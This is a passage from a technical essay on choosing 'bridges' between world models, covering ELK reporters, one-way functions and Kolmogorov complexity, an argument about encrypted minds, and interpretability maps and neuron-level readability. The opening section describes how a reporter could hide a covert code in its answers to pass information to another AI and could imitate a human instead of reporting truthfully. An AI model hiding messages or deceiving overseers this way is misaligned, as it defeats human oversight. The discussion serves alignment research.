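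A simpler version rewards a reporter for giving different answers when the predictor's state changes but the video doesn't. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter can use the state as a random seed. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the digits of the state to pick one. If a person would give tampering a 1% chance, its answers describe tampering in about 1% of states, whether or not any took place. Its answers therefore vary with the state, and it is hardly longer or slower than the ordinary human simulator.

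Answers picked this way may be useless to the second AI if it can't infer the state from them. But the reporter can use a simpler code, such as small changes in wording or arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. If tampering occurs in 1% of cases, an honest yes or no carries only 0.08 bits on average. A coded answer that is "yes" half the time can carry a full bit, about twelve times as much.

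Trainers can restrict the wording and require the answers to fit together. The reporter then has to hide its code in facts that nothing else constrains, such as events on the far side of the moon. Trainers could leave out questions about the moon, but the video also can't show whether undetectable tampering happened. The reporter might therefore use its answer about tampering to send whatever bit helps the second AI most. The Alignment Research Center considers it an extra pessimistic assumption that such a code is easy to compute, and it gave prizes to proposals that failed only under this assumption.

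One of these, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, lets the predictor learn about the situation only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. The predictor then has to predict the rest of the video. A human simulator would leave out facts that people can't infer, so the predictions should get worse. But the predictor could still ask what the original input was, or the two parts could develop a code. Penalties on long or unpredictable answers make these workarounds harder, but they may also make the predictions worse.

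Another family of entries compresses the state before the reporter sees it, keeping only what is needed to answer a large set of questions. The best compression might simulate a human, because it could then discard everything in the state that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure this is computationally feasible, since the most direct method lists every possible world. It expects the best compressor in practice would translate in some places and simulate a human in others.

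Researchers now train language models in a similar way. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The first model's reward rises as the reconstruction error falls. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal information that a model may encode but doesn't normally output, such as the native language of an essay's writer.

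Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. This finding isn't evidence of a deliberate code, but a false detail can earn a reward if the second model has learned which activations it goes with. To reduce the problem, Lek and colleagues model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of reconstructing a single activation.

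## When the intended meaning is expensive to compute

A world model can contain all the information about a fact in a form that takes an astronomical amount of computation to read, and a time penalty then counts against the right bridge. The case for the penalty assumes that the predictor has already computed what people want to know, so a translator only has to read the result.

### One-way functions

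A function f is one-way if some polynomial-time program computes it, but every polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, almost always fails to reverse it. Reversing f means finding x, or any other input with the same output, from f(x). Almost always failing means that, for any polynomial q, the chance of success on a random n-bit x is below 1/q(n) once n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

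A world model could use such a function to represent its states. Suppose the old model describes a dial with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The agent can turn the dial one step forward, with 0 following 9, and a buzzer sounds at 0. The utility is the position number. The new model stores position x as the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 11:

| Old position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
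|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The new model predicts a step forward by doubling its number and subtracting 11 if the result is more than 10. It predicts the buzzer when the number is 1. Both models' predictions are always correct and fast to compute.

De Blanc's φ⁻¹ maps old states to new ones by raising 2 to a power, and his φ maps new states back to old ones by finding that power. Only this pair of maps makes every term of his criterion zero. Both are easy to compute with ten positions. With a suitable 2,048-bit prime in place of 11, φ⁻¹ takes about 4,000 multiplications, while φ could take 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps if it tries the positions in turn. Faster methods exist, and a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, but cryptographers have long assumed that no method is practical on an ordinary computer at this size.

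The agent needs φ, the slow map, because its utility function takes old states as input. De Blanc's criterion ignores running time, so it selects φ. Choosing by description length would probably also select φ, since a very short program can try each position until the numbers match. Under Kt, the search's running time adds 2,048 bits to φ's score, so a fast bridge that is wrong on untested states could be chosen over φ even if its program were almost 2,000 bits longer.

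A learned model probably wouldn't store a dial this way, because adding one is at least as easy as doubling. So the dial is weak evidence that ordinary meanings are hard to read. The difficulty is more likely to come from the world than from the model. If the world contains a locked phone, an accurate model of the world has to include the encrypted bits in the phone's memory.

### Symmetry of information

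The dial's two maps have equally short programs if running time doesn't matter, because anyone can reverse f by trying every input. This is an instance of a general theorem. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. For any strings x and y of n bits,

K(x) + K(y | x) ≈ K(x, y) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y),

with an error of at most about log n bits. This is called symmetry of information, because x tells us as much about y as y does about x. Kolmogorov and Levin's proof uses exhaustive search, so it doesn't carry over to programs with a time limit, as Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, explain.

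In the 1990s, Longpré and Mocas, and Longpré and Watanabe, proved that if the symmetry holds for programs with a polynomial time limit, one-way functions don't exist. In the simplest case, f never gives two inputs the same output. Take a random n-bit x and let y = f(x). Describing x and y together takes about n bits, since a fast program can compute y from x. Describing y alone also takes about n bits, because y is as random as x. If the symmetry held, a fast program of about log n bits could turn y back into x. There are few enough programs of that length to run them all, so f would be easy to reverse.

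Longpré and his co-authors asked whether the converse was true. In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved a version of it, showing that one-way functions exist exactly when the symmetry fails on average. The symmetry fails on average when some efficient process generates pairs of strings that violate it with more than negligible probability. Their result uses a measure in which programs have access to shared random bits. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima extended it to ordinary randomised programs, which generate their own random bits and must print the right string at least two thirds of the time.

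If secure cryptography is possible, there are pairs of world models in which translation is quick in one direction and infeasible in the other. If secure cryptography is impossible, any quick translation that loses no information can be reversed quickly for most states that an efficient process could produce, at least for infinitely many state sizes.

These theorems use a strict time limit, not Kt's logarithmic penalty. *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity* (Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira) defines a randomized version of Kt and connects its symmetry to one-way functions too. It shows that if a failure of symmetry for some pairs always implied a failure on average, the existence of one-way functions would follow from the more basic assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time have no small circuits.

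One-way functions also make it harder to know whether a fast translator exists. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded description length is mildly hard to compute. "Mildly" means that every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for at least a small share of the strings of a given size, which could be as little as one in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the length of a typical bridge is hard to find.

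### Searching for a key or writing it in

Encryption with a secret key shows how differently the measures treat a meaning that is hard to read. Suppose the new model stores every old state encrypted under the same k-bit key, and the key is not in the model. One bridge tries every key until the result makes sense, which takes about 2ᵏ trials. Another has the key written into its program, which adds k bits. If the key has 128 bits, the rest of each program 1,000 bits, and each trial takes 2¹⁰ steps, the scores are:

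| Measure | Searching | Key written in |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 1,000 | 1,128 |
| Kt | 1,138 | 1,138 |
| S_Fast (2 × length + log₂ steps) | 2,138 | 2,266 |
| Gates in the unrolled circuit | about 5 × 10⁴³ | about 10⁴ |

Kt gives the same score, 1,138, to writing in the key, searching for it, or writing in half and searching for the other half, because it counts a bit of length the same as a doubling of time. S_Fast counts length twice, so searching scores better. Writing the key in scores much better on circuit size, because a search needs new gates for every trial.

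The searching program also has to recognise the right key. This takes little code if a wrong key produces obvious nonsense. But if every string of bits is a possible old state, the program has to store part of a known case to check its guesses against, which takes at least about 128 bits. Searching then doesn't make the program shorter, and a program with the key written in scores better under both Kt and S_Fast.

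The two programs compute the same map, so the choice between them doesn't affect what the agent values, but choosing a rival map could. Suppose a rival reads an unencrypted summary of the state in 2¹⁰ steps and is wrong whenever the summary is wrong. When wrong keys are easy to recognise, the rival is chosen under description length if it is shorter than 1,000 bits. The limit rises to 1,064 bits under S_Fast and 1,128 under Kt, so encryption gives the rival an advantage of at most 128 bits under these measures.

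Trying all the keys would take about 10²⁵ years at a billion steps a second. The map's Kt is a minimum over all programs, so it still takes into account the program with the key written in, but the agent can use that program only if someone supplies the key.

If each state is encrypted with a fresh key, the keys can't all be written into the program. Keys for a million states would take 128 million bits and wouldn't help with the next state. The 1,000-bit search still works, so the map's scores under description length, Kt and S_Fast don't change. But if the encryption is secure, the map no longer has a fast program, and computing it takes up to 10²⁵ years for each state.

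Choosing the smallest circuit now gives a very different result: a lookup table that is wrong for almost every state it doesn't contain. A table of a million tested states, at 256 bits each, needs about 3 × 10⁸ gates. A circuit that can decrypt any state needs about 5 × 10⁴³, unless someone finds a better attack. Each extra bit of key doubles the number of gates in the search but adds only one bit to its Kt score.

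### An argument about encrypted minds

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The dial is a simple example, because doubling the new number moves the hidden position forward by one without the computer having to work out the position. Fully homomorphic encryption does this for any computation. A computer without the key runs a program on encrypted inputs, and decrypting the output gives the same result as running the program on the unencrypted inputs. The contents of the computer's memory look random to anyone without the key.

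An argument published online in October 2025 applies this to minds, building on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

1. A finished physics would describe the universe's physical state. There are also facts about minds, of which the argument needs only beliefs. Reality, whatever it ultimately consists of, determines both.
2. Each physical state goes with exactly one mental state. A map h from physical to mental states therefore exists, though it may be very slow to compute. People who think that minds influence matter from outside physics would reject this step.
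3. A digital computer can be conscious. If someone gradually replaced a brain with a simulation that behaved identically, it would be strange for experience to fade or suddenly vanish along the way.
4. Fully homomorphic encryption can be secure against anything that physics allows anyone to compute in polynomial time, including with quantum computers.
5. A conscious program is still conscious when it runs encrypted with the key nearby. The encryption is only an extra layer, like a virtual machine. If a company encrypted its simulated workers and later decrypted their work, it would be odd to claim that it got the work without any experience taking place.
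6. Moving the key one centimetre away makes no difference. Repeating this can take the key a light year away.
7. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either, because nothing changes where the mind is.
8. The encrypted mind then knows things, such as what it is experiencing, that nobody can efficiently work out from the physical state.

The last step leaves three possibilities. The first is that even a complete description of reality can't efficiently determine the mind's contents, so the mind exceeds reality. The second is that reality has more computing power than physics does. If we ran a simulation with creatures living in it, for example, our universe would have more computing power than their physics. The third is that reality contains more information than physics describes, perhaps because high-level facts exist in their own right.

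The argument's author finds the first path the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. But if reality can compute so much, it is puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing. Strict physicalism is false on the second and third paths.

### Replies

Some readers preferred the first path because they saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents efficient to compute. The author answered that some process produces our experiences and that this process is probably fairly efficient, which is an intuition behind speed priors. If we see the result of a hard computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume the computation took place somewhere.

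This answer is open to doubt, because running the encrypted mind doesn't require breaking the encryption. The hard part is reading the mind from outside, and it isn't clear that a mind has to be read to have experiences.

One of the readers who preferred the first path also suggested that an observer might find the mind by modelling causes and effects in the encrypted memory, as one would with an ordinary brain. The reply was that someone studying an ordinary brain can see its inputs and outputs and notice when it returns to a similar state, but in the encrypted memory all of this looks like random bits to anyone without the key.

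Another reader suggested that the observer could encrypt a copy of itself with the mind's public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The copy could then examine the mind from inside. This may be possible, but it wouldn't help an agent choose an action, because the agent could compute its utility under the same encryption but couldn't read the result.

The most direct objection was an analogy between the mind and a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to an observer, but computing that appearance from the position of every particle may be infeasible. Nobody concludes from this that rainbows exceed physics. On this view, the argument rests on a confusion between what physics determines and what someone can efficiently reconstruct.

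The author replied that rainbows don't seem hard to reconstruct from the particles. Turbulence, for example, is hard to predict, but its present large-scale pattern is easy to read from the particles. If a rainbow were as hard to reconstruct as an encrypted mind, the author would apply the same three-way fork to it.

The author seems right that the rainbow is probably easy to reconstruct. The objector also seems right that physics doesn't necessarily leave something out just because that thing is hard to reconstruct. We can choose a bridge without settling their dispute, since both sides accept that h exists and may be infeasible to compute.

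The key's history is also a problem for step 8. If someone made the key in the past, an observer who knew the universe's whole history could look it up. The author replies that an experience shouldn't depend on the distant past, and that the encrypted state could in principle have arisen at random, without anyone making a key. But the known laws of physics can be run backwards, at least if measurement doesn't destroy information, so someone who knew the exact present state of everything could compute the past in time roughly proportional to how long ago the key existed. No real agent has a model that exact. A model that keeps a history is more realistic, and a bridge could read the key from it quickly.

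### A utility function that values minds

Suppose an agent's old model lists minds and how well each is doing, and its utility function adds up their welfare. The new model describes only particles and memory cells, and the map h is a bridge from it to the old model. Every mind in the tested states is either a living brain or an unencrypted simulation, so a bridge can pass the tests whether or not it counts encrypted minds.

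To count an encrypted mind, a bridge has to find its key. If the key comes from 128 random bits, this takes up to 3 × 10³⁸ trials. Even a linear penalty of one bit per 10²⁰ steps would add more than 10¹⁸ bits, so the agent would choose a bridge that leaves encrypted minds out. A strict time limit would have the same effect. Kt adds only 128 bits if the bridge already contains the decryption method, so the agent could choose a bridge that counts encrypted minds or one that leaves them out.

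Choosing a bridge by description length may still count encrypted minds. Suppose a bridge counts a memory as holding a mind if some short, fast program can decode one from its contents. This covers encrypted minds without mentioning encryption, and a version that stops after a certain number of steps is longer because it must include that number. But if the shortest bridge that passes the tests is a list of familiar formats, it also excludes encrypted minds.

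An agent that leaves encrypted minds out of its utility calculation has disturbing incentives. If suffering minds lower its utility, it can remove the loss by encrypting them and deleting the keys. It also has no reason to keep a server running for a million happy encrypted minds. The location of a key matters far too much. A mind counts while its key is in readable memory, where a fast bridge can use it, but is worth nothing once someone deletes the key.

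Anyone who accepts steps 5 to 7 would call this omission an error, since none of these changes affects the mind's experience. People who reject those steps could find it acceptable. They might also say that the designers never considered encrypted minds, so the old utility function doesn't determine whether to count them.

Another defence of the omission is that the agent can't help a mind it can't read. This is weak, because even without reading anything, the agent can keep a server running or refuse to encrypt an unhappy mind. If the agent encrypted the mind itself, it also knows what is inside.

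A better defence of the time penalty starts from a familiar objection to the idea that minds are computations. With enough freedom of interpretation, one can read almost any computation into the changing states of a rock. An agent that counted every mind it could decode this way would find minds everywhere. Some philosophers respond by allowing only interpretations that take a realistic amount of computation. A time penalty similarly disfavours interpretations that take a long time to compute.

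But a limit on the decoder's Levin complexity could exclude the rock and keep the encrypted mind. A decoder for the rock has to do practically the whole computation itself, while a decoder for the encrypted mind is short and fast once it contains the key. The only slow part is finding that decoder, which takes 2¹²⁸ trials. A time limit on the bridge excludes both, because the bridge has to find the decoder.

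An agent could adopt a map that counts encrypted minds even though it can't evaluate the map exactly. It would have to estimate the result, perhaps from records of what people had encrypted. But any block of random-looking data might contain minds, and if utility has no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous number of them could outweigh everything the agent can see.

### How secure is the encryption?

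If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, one-way functions don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in December 2026 that whether P equals NP was still an open question, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved a simpler variant, that the classes VP and VNP differ. Proving that P and NP differ wouldn't settle whether one-way functions exist. According to Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, it is unknown whether they would exist even if NP problems were hard on average.

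Exhaustive search also isn't always the best way to find a key. A computer-checked proof supports Majumdar's claim that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, in time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Anthropic model found the core of the method without human input.

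One can write the search for a key as such a problem, with about one variable per gate of the encryption circuit. If the circuit grows only in proportion to the key's length, breaking long enough keys would take far fewer than 2ᵏ steps, and a program that searches for the key would score lower on Kt than one with the key written in. This speedup makes no difference at realistic sizes, at least with OpenAI's algorithm for the same result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

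Recent results on lattices matter more for encrypted minds. Most homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which one must recover secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. The most efficient schemes use Ring-LWE, a version with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE.

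CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, reports that the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps for a fixed rank, where n is the size of a block and the rank is the number of structured blocks. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on encryption may depend heavily on whether someone can improve this dependence on rank.

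The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack helps only when the blocks are extremely large, while the standards and planned standards use sizes from 256 to 1,024. Homomorphic schemes often use sizes in the thousands or tens of thousands, which are closer to the range where the attack would help, but CIRG gives no estimate for them.

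The argument about encrypted minds still holds, because Step 4 rules out only polynomial-time attacks, and n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial. Homomorphic encryption can also use unstructured lattices, though this requires larger keys and slower computation. CIRG reports no better attack on those lattices and views some of Anthropic's other findings as evidence that they are secure.

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said that the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, so there is no sign that they affect homomorphic encryption. The companies haven't published their methods, but they advise moving to post-quantum cryptography, so the weaknesses are presumably in older systems, which rely on problems such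 as factoring and reversing the dial's function.

Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Discoveries like this could change the values of an agent with a strict time limit. If someone published a fast enough attack on homomorphic encryption, the agent would start giving full weight to encrypted minds it had previously given none.

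## Experiments with maps of different power on neural networks

Most bridges in the earlier examples are imaginary, but researchers who study neural networks build real ones. They look for a map from a network's activations to variables that people understand, and have to decide how powerful that map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares maps ranging from a selection of neurons to small neural networks. The most powerful maps could make a network with random weights look as if it had learned an algorithm.

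### Swapping part of a network's state

One of the researchers' tasks starts with four short lists of numbers in two pairs. The answer is yes if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained on the task could be described as running this algorithm.

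Their test is the interchange intervention. Suppose the first pair matches in input 1 but the second doesn't, so the right answer is no. In input 2, the first pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on input 1 but copy in the result for the first pair from input 2, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm answers yes. Doing the same to a network takes four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations of one layer, h₁ and h₂.
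2. Apply a map φ that rewrites each list of activations as an equally long list of new numbers, with certain positions reserved for the first pair's result.
3. Copy the numbers in those positions from φ(h₂) into φ(h₁).
4. Apply the reverse map φ⁻¹, put the result back into the network and let the remaining layers finish.

The intervention succeeds if the network now outputs yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With two equally common outputs, guessing would score 50%. The researchers fit φ on a separate set of interventions to make as many of them succeed as possible. De Blanc's criterion also uses a map and a reverse map, and compares what two models predict after an action.

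Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to correspond to a group of neurons. A linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations, so a variable can be spread across every neuron in the layer. The non-linear maps are small reversible neural networks, which become more powerful with more layers or more units per layer.

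### What the more powerful maps find

The network for the matching task had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did better, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. A ten-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect in all three layers. From the linear maps alone, someone might have concluded that the network represents the pairs early on and then loses that information.

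Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned to compare anything, so the map must have done much of the computation.

In another experiment, the task was to determine, given three pairs P, Q and R, whether P and Q both match or Q and R both match. One algorithm evaluates "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, and another evaluates Q and "P or R". They always give the same answer, but linear maps could distinguish them: in the later layers the second algorithm fitted better, while the first algorithm's fit fell towards 50%. With non-linear maps both fitted almost perfectly in most layers, so the test no longer helped to determine which one the network used.

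The researchers then experimented on Pythia, a family of language models. Each model receives a short text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi giving something to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name.

Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task. Non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights.

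The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. So the accuracy of the most powerful map shows little about the model. The size of the map needed for a given accuracy is more informative, because training makes the variable easier to read.

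### A map can exist without being learnable

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect φ exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

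The activations then identify the input. In effect, φ can look up the algorithm's output after each swap and return activations that make the remaining layers produce it. Any algorithm for the task therefore fits any such network, regardless of how the network works. The map is a lookup table like C in the example of the two counters, except that it could need infinitely many entries.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find this map by training. For the matching task, the researchers tried an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers unchanged and does all the comparing at the end. Every kind of map stayed at about 50% accuracy. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it got above 99% on them, so it could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

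The network kept the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. But it gave inputs with the same answer very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest of these were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for the closest activations from inputs with different answers.

The most useful result for choosing a bridge comes from a change to the language test. In the main experiment the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the training sentences. The researchers repeated it on the largest model with entirely new names:

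| Model | Names in the test | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Familiar | Low | Perfect |
| Untrained | New | Low | Low |
| Trained | Familiar | Nearly perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | New | Fairly high | Perfect |

The map for the untrained model had probably learned separately, for each name, which activations would make the model produce it. That is useless for names outside its training data. The trained model handles all names in a similar way, so a map can rely on that similarity when it is given a new name.

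Failing to find a good map is only limited evidence that none exists. Accuracy often stayed low for thousands of training steps and then jumped. In one of five further versions of the largest model, the researchers found no good map even though the model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough.

### Which constraint should do the work?

Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma because a linear map could miss information that the network stores non-linearly, while a powerful map could add information of its own. They know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. They can't formally justify favouring linear maps, though they find it tempting because the accuracy of those maps follows the network's own performance. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they too can partly learn the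 task. A penalty on length or time would settle the trade-off only after someone had chosen its weight, as with A and B.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) responded that the definition of running an algorithm doesn't need a limit on maps. They accept a map as enough if swaps through it always have the predicted effect, because such a map gives people control over the network. But they don't think every such map provides a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, and they want this requirement to rule out the contrived maps.

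Their example is a small circuit for the matching task that computes only the first pair's result and the final answer. The second pair matches exactly when the first pair's result and the final answer agree, so its result can be worked out from those two. A map can therefore recover the full algorithm from the circuit, although no part of the circuit compares the second pair by itself. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair separately, she should also be able to do it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm was a poor description of what she had learned, however well it fitted the first test.

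The experiment with new names supports this view, since requiring generalisation removed the false match with the untrained model and kept the true one. Geiger and colleagues slightly overstate the support from the other experiments. They write that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps, but this was true only for some algorithms, such as the one that copies the first list.

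They also give a reason to start with linear maps. In work they cite, variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would be right on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables that way.

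Tests of generalisation are limited for bridges. Researchers could hold back some names because they knew the right answer for any name. They can hold back cases of undetectable tampering only by staging them, and a case that someone has staged and checked is a tested state. On untested states, the choice of bridge still depends on some preference among maps. Geiger and colleagues observe that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, which supports a preference for short bridges more than for fast ones.

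### Reading a model when its answer is wrong

A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only when people would give the wrong label. Researchers can run a similar test when a model itself gives a wrong answer. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations, and check whether it still predicts the correct label.

In 2023, researchers created such cases on purpose by training "quirky" language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a particular name appeared in the question. Linear probes could usually still recover the right answer, especially from the middle layers. But the models had also learned to answer correctly when a different name appeared, so the right answer was probably somewhere inside them.

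Models that have gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, are a more natural test. This training makes a model do worse on questions about that knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a set of cybersecurity questions to compare the neurons of such models with those of the originals. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that answers these questions wrongly may still have it.

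Shone and Dunlap also compared weak and strong maps for detecting harmful text. For the weak maps, they picked individual neurons by what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output, without training on labelled examples. These detectors generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. This doesn't settle which kind would be better when the labels are wrong, because a trained classifier can learn the labellers' mistakes, whereas these neurons formed without the labels.

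A simple map can also be built without labels. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a "lens" that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens is a linear map, calculated from how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's output. It uncovered reasoning that didn't appear in the model's written text.

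Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then improved the lens, mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The new version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It is still a single linear map for each layer, so the gain came from estimating the map better, not from making it more powerful. But a concept that a model is ready to express isn't necessarily true, or even what the model's other computations treat as true, so a lens like this could just as easily read out a human simulator's answer.

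### Are individual neurons already readable?

The simplest bridge would read a few neurons directly. In a network with a million neurons, specifying one takes 20 bits, so a list of a hundred takes about 2,000 bits. By comparison, a linear map on 1,024 activations has about a million weights, or 17 million bits at 16 bits each. If individual neurons had clear meanings, a direct reading could be very short and very fast, and it would score better on almost any of the measures than a bridge that had to contain a model of human reasoning.

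For years most researchers thought it was hopeless to explain a network through its individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they could trace the causes of a model's behaviour directly through the neurons.

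In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He argues that neurons that look incoherent often started with a sensible function that gradually expanded. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

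Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentage, which depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

In November, a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more direct tests on a different Qwen model, which sends each piece of text through a selection of its parts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those parts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

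Those tests measure prediction, as Geiger and colleagues ask, but telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly, so they would help less with a bridge that depends on weak activations.

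Research from Anthropic's Fellows Program separates what makes a neuron fire from what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

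This makes the neuron easier to understand, but it reveals a word the model may write next, whereas a bridge needs facts about the world. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A bridge could therefore read the fact, but it would have to combine many neurons, which makes it longer than one that reads a single neuron.

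The amount to read also grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many for each piece of text. The number grows with model size, much as it did for the predictor whose translator always had to read 1% of its nodes.

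Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one can know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* had already found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the directions in which activations vary most, which come from a linear map.

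Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron fails if its inputs must be related but passes if only its contribution matters. For a bridge, the most relevant test is whether the neuron keeps its meaning in states nobody has checked, and neither a short description nor a single main function guarantees this.

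Direct reading seems easier to justify than it did a few years ago, at least for concepts that affect a language model's next word. The evidence is much weaker for a fact like whether the diamond is still in the vault, which may have no dedicated neuron and no effect on the predicted video.

### Running time in networks of fixed size

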